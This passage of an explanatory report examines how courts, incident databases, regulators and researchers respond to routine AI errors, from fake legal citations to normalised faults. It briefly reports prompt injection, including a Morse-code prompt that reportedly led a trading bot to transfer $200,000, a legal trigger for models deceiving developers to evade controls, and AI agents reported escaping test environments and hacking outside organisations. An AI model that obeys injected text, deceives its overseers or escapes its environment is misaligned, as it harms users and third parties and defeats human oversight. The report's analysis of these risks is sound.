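The rule Castel applied doesn't cover the kind of motion these lawyers filed, so Manasco used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. Castel had found bad faith largely in what Mata's lawyers did after Avianca challenged them, but Manasco found its equivalent in the filing itself. Courts had been warning lawyers about fake citations for two years, and Butler Snow had told its own lawyers in June 2023 to check anything an AI tool gave them. Given those warnings, she wrote, using unchecked citations was "recklessness in the extreme".

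Each published case makes it harder for the next lawyer to claim an innocent mistake, which is the clearest way familiarity has raised the standard that courts enforce. Manasco also refused to count the lawyers' public embarrassment in their favour, though Castel had done so.

Her argument for a harsher penalty is less convincing. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there wouldn't be so many cases. But far more lawyers were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so fake citations could have increased even if fines had made each lawyer more careful. EDRM, an organisation that deals with electronic evidence, argues for more calibrated sanctions in *Reasonable or Overreach*.

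In September 2025 a California appeals court fined attorney Amir Mostafavi $10,000 in Noland v. Land of the Free. Mostafavi had written drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, run them through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed them without reading them. Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were made up. He said he hadn't known that AI often invents sources. The judges replied that the press had covered the problem for years and that the State Bar had issued guidance on it in November 2023.

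Mostafavi's ignorance still helped him a little. The judges believed he hadn't meant to mislead them, which was partly why they chose what they called a "conservative" fine. The amount wasn't unusual. In 2013, long before ChatGPT, another California court had put the usual range of fines for hopeless appeals at $6,000 to $12,500. Two months after the Mostafavi ruling, the California Court of Appeal's *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025) cited it in holding another lawyer responsible for fabricated legal authority.

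English judges have combined stern warnings with fairly restrained penalties. In a claim against the London borough of Haringey, lawyers cited five cases that didn't exist and later called the problem "cosmetic errors". According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie couldn't establish that AI was to blame, but he still referred the legal team to their regulators and made them pay wasted costs, the costs their conduct had caused.

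A higher-level panel of the High Court then heard the case together with a similar one against Qatar National Bank, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The panel decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers involved. But it told law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands their duties when using AI, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports. It warned that courts would in future ask whether they had taken such measures.

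In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in Fletcher v. Experian that if ignorance of the risks had ever excused a lawyer for failing to check a brief, "it is certainly no longer so" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The brief had 21 errors, and the judges found the lawyer's explanations "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable", according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). But her $2,500 sanction was half of what Castel had imposed in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports.

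### Are there still more cases every year?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about content that AI made up. The list had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The British barrister Lee keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

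Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on made-up material, whether or not anyone was punished, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Its total is therefore not a count of punished lawyers, though people often read it that way. Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 of these in October, compared with 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

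The worldwide total may be growing more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would have about 200, though he may still find more decisions from those months. He told Robert that the decline is largely due to better AI models and tools. Tougher penalties may also have helped, but the counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

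The errors are also becoming harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A judge can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that a quotation isn't in it. Some of the decline could therefore be due to errors going unnoticed.

Even at its peak, the problem affected a tiny share of court cases. Clio, which makes software for law firms, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been one documented instance for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023, though it acknowledges that many more probably went uncaught. Still, fake citations have become common enough that the legal database Lexis is adding a standard notice to decisions that refer to "unverifiable citations", according to the UNC Law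 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Have penalties risen for similar conduct?

A fair comparison must account for how lawyers behaved once someone questioned their citations. The table includes this for eight American rulings. Details of the Colorado, Oregon and Ninth Circuit cases come from Vaquill, and those of the Tenth Circuit case come from Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

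| Ruling | Lawyers' response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mata, New York, June 2023 | Defended the fake cases | $5,000, shared with their firm |
| Crabill, Colorado, November 2023 | Blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| Johnson, Alabama, July 2025 | Admitted the mistake within days | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral |
| Noland, California, September 2025 | Admitted the mistake but called the errors isolated | $10,000 |
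| Couvrette, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they supported | $110,204 |
| Amarsingh, Tenth Circuit, February 2026 | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and referral |
| Fletcher, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| Lnu, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction that didn't mention AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

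Penalties for lawyers who hid something vary widely, but they haven't risen steadily over time. Colorado suspended a lawyer within months of the Mata case, and the lawyer in Fletcher received a lighter penalty than Mata's lawyers did. The judges in both Fletcher and Lnu indicated that more candour could have reduced the penalty. Concealment also seems to have made things worse for the driverless taxi company Cruise.

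Fines for lawyers who promptly admitted the mistake haven't clearly risen either. Manasco's survey of earlier cases lists several such fines, ranging from $500 to $3,000, and the $1,000 fine in Amarsingh is within that range. But Kusmin Amarsingh was a lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claim, so the court had no client to protect from her. Manasco's own ruling is the best evidence that some judges have become stricter, because the three lawyers in that case hadn't lied about the citations or ignored an earlier warning from the court.

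The typical fine also appears modest in Vaquill's figures. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers record a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000, less than Castel imposed in 2023. Only 116 entries record a professional sanction. About 97% of the entries date from 2025 or 2026, so the figures mostly describe recent practice. However, the payments include orders to pay the other side's costs as well as fines, and an entry may record only an early stage of a case.

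Some of the most striking sums are orders to pay costs, which depend partly on how much work the mistake caused. A large one may therefore reflect an expensive dispute more than an angry judge. In May 2025 a California court ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 in fees and costs. A year later an Ontario lawyer had to pay the province's legal regulator $31,150. *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, a 2026 article in Law Times, quotes an expert who called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

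Record penalties also become more likely as the number of cases grows, even if no judge becomes stricter. If each case had a 1% chance of ending in a penalty of over $100,000, whatever the year, the chance of at least one such penalty would have been about 4% for the four cases involving American lawyers in 2023 and about 97% for the 361 cases in 2026.

Some of the harsher rulings involve repeat offenders, and there could hardly have been any repeat offenders in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000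 over false citations in three filings. A Florida court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 hallucinations, and Law360 emphasized his lack of remorse in its headline, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

Even lawyers who repeat the error don't always get a larger fine. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal with 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. The court fined him $5,000 for them, the same amount as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

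Judges now generally expect more care than they did in 2023, but the consequences for a lawyer who falls short depend heavily on the court. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls the judicial response "fragmented and uneven" and attributes this to a lack of coordinated data.

### Who pays for the machine's mistake?

In all of these cases, the courts penalised people for failing to check AI output, rather than the company that made the AI. That doesn't mean they considered the company blameless, since a court's power to discipline lawyers covers those who take part in its cases, and OpenAI was not a party to Mata v. Avianca.

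Lawyers remain responsible for AI errors even when they use a specialist tool. Vaquill reports that the Sixth Circuit warned in April 2026 that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers. The case involved a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Westlaw. Judges now expect lawyers to assume that AI output may be wrong, whereas courts in the Horizon prosecutions presumed that the computer was right.

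Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check the other side's citations too. In Noland, the court declined to make Mostafavi pay the opponents anything, partly because they hadn't noticed the fake citations. The ABA Journal describes a case in which a trial judge relied on fake cases and the losing side appealed. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but let it stand, because the losing side's lawyer hadn't objected and had included the citations in a draft order.

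Employers can sometimes avoid penalties for their lawyers' AI errors. Judge Manasco did not penalize Butler Snow because it had warned its lawyers about AI, required permission to use it for research and responded seriously to the mistake. This gives firms a good reason to adopt AI policies, but it may also tempt some to write strict ones without giving staff enough time to follow them.

Customers, by contrast, are not expected to check what a chatbot tells them. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

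Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that the duty to check can fall on the company that deploys a system instead of the person who uses it.

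Clients who pay for professional work can be more forgiving than judges. Manasco complained that an Alabama government agency had kept one of the three lawyers on after learning about the false citations. The Australian government was fairly lenient too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for that country's employment department on the computer system behind welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

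In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department kept the report and said that its recommendations hadn't changed. The department seems to have treated the false references as a defect that justified a partial refund, whereas a court might have thrown the document out. The case shows that a client can enforce a standard without ending the relationship, but one refund can't show whether clients are becoming stricter.

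Insurers have responded more broadly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Other insurers see an opportunity, and in 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

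An insurer can have good reason to exclude AI even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do, because many customers may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss. It will pay an average of $1 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will very rarely face more than five in a year. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in 1,000 it will owe $1 billion. A business whose policy excludes AI has to bear such a loss itself or try to recover it from the developer, whose contract may limit what it owes.

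## What happens to incident reporting when errors become routine?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to write up consultations, and the tool sometimes adds a symptom the patient never mentioned. The error reaches the hospital's incident records only if a doctor notices it, considers it abnormal, and has a reason and a way to report it, and somebody then logs the report. As the tool becomes familiar, fewer errors may get through each of these steps. The numbers in this table are invented.

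| Step | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Doctor notices | 500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Doctor thinks it abnormal | 400 (80%) | 300 (25%) |
| Doctor reports it | 200 (50%) | 120 (40%) |
| Hospital logs it | 100 (50%) | 60 (50%) |

Errors have tripled, but logged errors have fallen by 40%, because the share that gets logged has dropped from 10% to 2%. Complacency explains a little of this drop, since doctors notice a smaller share of errors. Most of it comes from a change in what they consider abnormal. An invented symptom alarmed them in the first year, but by the third they delete it without reporting it, as they would a typo.

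The log would look the same if the developer had cut the errors to 600 and 10% of them had still been logged. A manager would have to check some of the notes independently to find out which had happened.

Doctors who correct an error without reporting it may be acting sensibly. Deleting an incorrect symptom takes seconds, filing a report takes minutes, and the tenth report of the same fault seems to add nothing. But the hospital needs those reports to learn that the fault is becoming more common, and the patients most at risk are those whose doctors didn't notice it.

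### How AI failures get into public databases

For a failure to reach a public database, somebody outside the organisation also has to hear about it. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, but the two best-known collections of AI failures depend mostly on what journalists, courts and companies choose to publish.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its rules. Editors look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. They normally leave out routine outages, wrong answers that nobody relied on, and made-up material that somebody caught in a private draft. The hospital's invented symptoms would therefore rarely qualify unless a doctor acted on one.

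Editors can also record a repeat of a known failure as a "variant" of the earlier incident, or put a series of events into one record. For example, one record covers at least 13 times that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. This makes sense for a database meant to help people prevent repeats, but the hundredth case of a familiar error may add nothing to the incident count.

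The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated monitor that uses only news, drawn from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly cause harm; and unrelated news. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, because software would probably mistake later articles for coverage of a new event.

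The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sorts entries imperfectly. In early December 2026, it had two entries for what appears to be the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, after investors began to fear that AI could break its encryption. Of the eight entries dated December 5 at the time, five were hazards. One was a warning about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The monitor's total of about 19,660 therefore includes speeches and is not a count of AI accidents alone.

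An error that has become routine is also less likely to make the news. A newspaper might report the first patient whose notes contain an invented symptom, but probably not the thousandth. Atherton and McGregor say that their database probably overrepresents spectacular events and may omit harms that happen inside private organisations or as part of ordinary administration.

Fake legal citations give some idea of how much a general database can miss. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 19 records between May and July 2026 in a category covering errors in legal filings, policy documents and journalism. Charlotin's list of court decisions about made-up material has 435 from the second quarter of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and some of Charlotin's cases may not meet the database's definition of harm, but neither difference comes close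 to explaining the gap.

Some repetitive harms still make the news. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in Atherton's roundup, with 27 of the 148 new records, and TIME reports that incidents involving deepfake video now outnumber those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Each scam has a new victim, often with a name and a financial loss. A symptom that an AI invents and a doctor deletes has no obvious victim, which may keep such routine errors out of the news as much as their lack of novelty does.

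Changes in coverage are hard to interpret for the same reason. TIME also reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, but journalists may have lost interest in them, or there may have been fewer. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some get a shrinking share, but it measures media reports, not how often the harms occur.

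### What do the yearly counts show?

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor reached a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with an average of 326 a month over six months. People often cite such figures as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, but a count depends on three things:

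recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The database's count rose by 55%, but incidents per use could have risen or fallen. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the database recorded the same share of incidents as before, incidents per use fell by 22%. If the share recorded also halved, incidents per use rose by 55%.

Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of how much a technology is used. Airlines know how far they fly people, so aviation deaths can be counted per passenger mile, and according to the AI Incident Database that rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970. Waymo publishes its mileage, but neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's database has a matching total for chatbots, hiring programs or deepfake tools. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can't replace a measure of use,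 because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making anybody safer.

The share of incidents recorded also changes with the editors' interests. At least 15 of the 148 records in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. These records preserve cases that foreign media had largely ignored, but Atherton warns that they don't measure how often harm occurs there. The rules for inclusion change too, because the AI Incident Database uses "adaptive criteria", which expand as new cases come up.

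Surveys don't depend on news coverage, but they still depend on what people consider an incident. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Failures may have become concentrated in a few organisations, or some organisations may have stopped calling their failures incidents, as the hospital's doctors did.

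The databases are much better evidence of how a kind of failure happened and what people did about it, or that it exists at all, than of how often it happens. One well-documented case can show that a driverless car might drive onto a flooded road, even if many similar cases are missing from the databases.

### How NASA got used to a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept a known fault. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between the sections of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers overruled them, and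 the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

NASA had known for years that the O-rings were eroding. Vaughan found that people there had consistently followed NASA's procedures and had sincerely come to believe that the erosion was an acceptable risk. She had expected to find managers who had broken the rules under pressure to launch.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how shuttle engineers came to discount the warnings. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded what they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Some damage happened so often that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

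Standards can drift a long way if people compare each fault with the last one they accepted. Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst they accepted before. After ten such decisions, none of which looked reckless, they could be accepting damage 2.6 times as bad as at the start.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 missions safely before the Challenger disaster. Even if every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe missions in a row would have been about 38%.

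NASA's reporting system made the drift harder to see. The official investigation found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies was focused only on those "outside the data base", meaning unlike anything on record. A fault therefore became less likely to stand out the more often it occurred. Safety staff generally heard about a problem only if engineers had defined it as serious. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the people in charge of safety could miss how serious the problem was without anyone hiding anything.

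After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies so that it could track problems over time. But in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA knew that foam had been coming off for years. Days after the accident, the program's manager held up a piece of foam about the same size and said, "We were comfortable with it." Better records hadn't helped, because the people reading them no longer saw foam as a danger.

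### Are AI companies making the same mistake?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. One of his concerns is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI system reads. Developers know that their models may follow such instructions, yet they increasingly let models take consequential actions. Rehberger argues that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

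Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for AI systems than it was for the shuttle. Cold weather on a launch day is a matter of chance, but an attacker can wait until an AI system controls something worth stealing. A company could run an AI agent safely for a year only because nobody had yet tried to trick it.

Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. Atherton's roundup now includes a possible example. In May 2026, an X user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens.

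Not every tolerated AI error is normalisation, though. *The Entire Internet is Reverting to Beta*, a university blog post about a 2025 article in The Atlantic, complains that people have little patience with each other's mistakes but seem to accept AI's. Someone who expects a chatbot to make things up, and checks its answers, hasn't lowered a standard. Vaughan's idea fits better when an organisation stops treating a fault as unacceptable without new evidence that it is safe. A clear example would be a company that required a person to approve every action by its AI agent, then dropped the rule because nothing had gone wrong.

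### Which failures do companies have to report?

A legal duty can protect reporting from this kind of drift if it specifies exactly what must be reported. The table compares four rules, two of which have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The national authority where it happened |
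| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | A crash with the system in use shortly before or during it | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some minor ones | NHTSA, the federal road safety agency |

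California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. The European duty applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

The American crash order has the most fixed triggers. A company has to report any crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital or sets off an airbag, regardless of how many such crashes it has already had or whether anyone finds the new one surprising. The order's weakness is that it covers only crashes. When Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes without hitting anything, the order didn't require a report, although those incidents led to a recall.

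Regulators can still change a fixed reporting trigger. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some less serious ones. For example, companies no longer had to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle needed towing. Crash totals from before and after June 2025 therefore aren't directly comparable. But researchers can allow for the change because NHTSA announced it, unlike the shift in what the hospital's doctors considered abnormal.

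The European trigger for reporting is partly fixed, because a death counts however routine errors have become. But the company has to report a death only after establishing that its AI system caused it or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If a program overlooks a tumour and the patient later dies, the hospital may blame the cancer, or the radiologist who should have caught the mistake. Staff used to the program's misses may be especially unlikely to ask whether it contributed. Deciding whether a system has breached somebody's fundamental rights takes even more judgement.

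California's law combines both types. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, which is a fairly clear test. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might well report the first such deception it sees, but after a hundred it could conclude that the latest case doesn't show any increase. This trigger is the most exposed to normalisation of all those in the table, and it covers some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

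The injury requirement also leaves a gap. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor carried a report that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Such an escape wouldn't meet California's loss-of-control test if nobody was hurt, so the developer's duty to report it would probably depend on the vaguer test for deception.

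### What makes people report a near miss?

None of these rules would cover a lawyer who finds a fake citation just before filing a brief. The AI Incident Database wouldn't normally record the case either. Its editors count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm in a real event. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event counts, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't.

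Aviation collects many more of its near misses. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

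Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send the Aviation Safety Reporting System confidential accounts of dangerous situations, including their own mistakes. NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate pilots, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate them, generally won't fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and meet some other conditions.

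That protection gives people a reason to report even mistakes they consider ordinary. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may think it happens all the time, but reporting it could still save her licence. The hospital's doctors have no such reason to report the tenth invented symptom.

The law can strongly affect how many incidents people report. In 2001 Denmark gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in its first year. Nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting what they had previously kept to themselves, since flying can't have become 65 times as dangerous. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to protection and how much to compulsion.

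People also need to see that reporting achieves something. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in Australian hospitals and found that the most common barrier to reporting was a lack of feedback, which more than half of each group mentioned. A doctor who reports that an AI tool invented a symptom, hears nothing back and sees the same error the next week has little reason to report it again.

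Many people who use AI at work have neither protection nor feedback when they report its errors. An employee who reports a chatbot's mistake may have to admit using it without permission, and the developer may never reply. Frequent errors also discourage reporting. A pilot might have a handful of near misses in a year, but a doctor might correct an AI note-taking tool every day, and few people would write a report each time, even with complete immunity. The hospital could instead save the tool's draft alongside the version the doctor signs, which would record every correction whether or not the doctor thought the error was unusual.

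## When should an imperfect system be released, and how should its errors be handled?

Waiting for an AI system to become nearly perfect can do more harm than releasing it when it is slightly better than a person, because people take years to adopt a new technology. But this argument depends on the system continuing to improve and on its early failures not putting people off for good. After release, developers have fairly reliable ways to make people more forgiving of errors, but it is much harder to get people to rely on a system only when it is right.

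### The cost of waiting

A company that releases an imperfect system early can learn from real use, and its customers may not expect much yet. But an early error can do the most damage. The lawyer who looks up court rulings had good reason to abandon a tool that failed the first time she used it, but not one that failed after 20 correct answers.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The table shows two of their scenarios, from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

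| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

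A simple formula shows where the benefit comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × share of deaths they avoid

The next table shows the results of this formula for simplified versions of the scenarios, which assume 37,000 deaths a year and steady growth in adoption and safety. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that Americans would travel more, but early release still saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting.

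| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 | 780,000 |
| Release in 2020, but people adopt the cars half as fast | 405,000 |
| Release in 2020, but a backlash delays adoption until 2045 | 280,000 |
| Release in 2020, but the cars never get more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Wait until 2040 | 400,000 |

In the first scenario, only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Releasing early helps mainly because many more people are using driverless cars by the time the cars are very safe. That advantage disappears if early release permanently halves the speed of adoption, and waiting is far better if the early cars never improve.

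RAND's model doesn't predict which of these will happen. RAND explains that users enter assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve.

### Could a backlash make early release a mistake?

Kalra herself raised the most serious objection, that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. She thought the best time for release was probably "somewhere in between" when the system is slightly better than average and when it is nearly perfect.

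By the simplified figures, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash that delayed adoption until 2045 was above about 75%. A longer delay would lower that threshold. In the one major test so far, the backlash was less damaging than Kalra feared. Cruise lost its driverless permits after the 2023 crash in San Francisco, but Waymo kept operating.

When RAND published the report, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a start-up working on driverless vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

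In practice, it is also hard to prove that a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a driverless car's reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. To show that a 10% reduction in deaths wasn't luck, a fleet would have to drive over 30 billion miles, far enough that average drivers would have been involved in about 400 deaths. An 80% reduction could be detected after roughly 600 million miles.

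Even someone who cares only about saving lives has a good reason to want a large safety margin at release. A company that believes its car is 10% safer could easily be wrong, and it might not find out for years.

A small release can provide some of the evidence without exposing the whole country to the risk. RAND's article suggests that self-driving cars would improve much faster if many people used them. But Waymo built its safety record with only a few thousand cars, which suggests that a developer can learn a great deal before selling millions. Adoption would still start late, though, and most of the benefit in RAND's scenarios comes from starting early.

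### Letting people adjust the answers

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. They told participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between the model and their own judgement. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

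The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In another study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for five, and 68% for two. A change of two percentiles does little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have valued having a say more than being able to correct large errors.

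The fourth study tested error tolerance more directly. The researchers assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts with the model, either accepting its answers unchanged or adjusting them, and then told them how far off the forecasts had been. Only the people who could not adjust the answers became significantly less satisfied and less confident, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the answers chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

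Limiting how much people can adjust the model's forecasts seems to improve accuracy. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by at most 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, and those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2. People who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. These comparisons are imperfect because participants chose their own method, and careless forecasters may have preferred to work alone.

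Limiting how much users can adjust a model's output could be dangerous when the user knows something the model doesn't. A nurse who knows that a patient is allergic to a drug needs to be able to reject the model's recommendation, not just reduce the dose by 5%. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which supply-chain experts improved forecasts by making large changes but wasted effort on small ones.

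Later experiments have supported the benefit of adjustment, though not perfectly. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, only partly confirmed it and reported problems reproducing the earlier results. In their study, letting people choose how the model was trained also reduced aversion, but letting them change the information it used did not.

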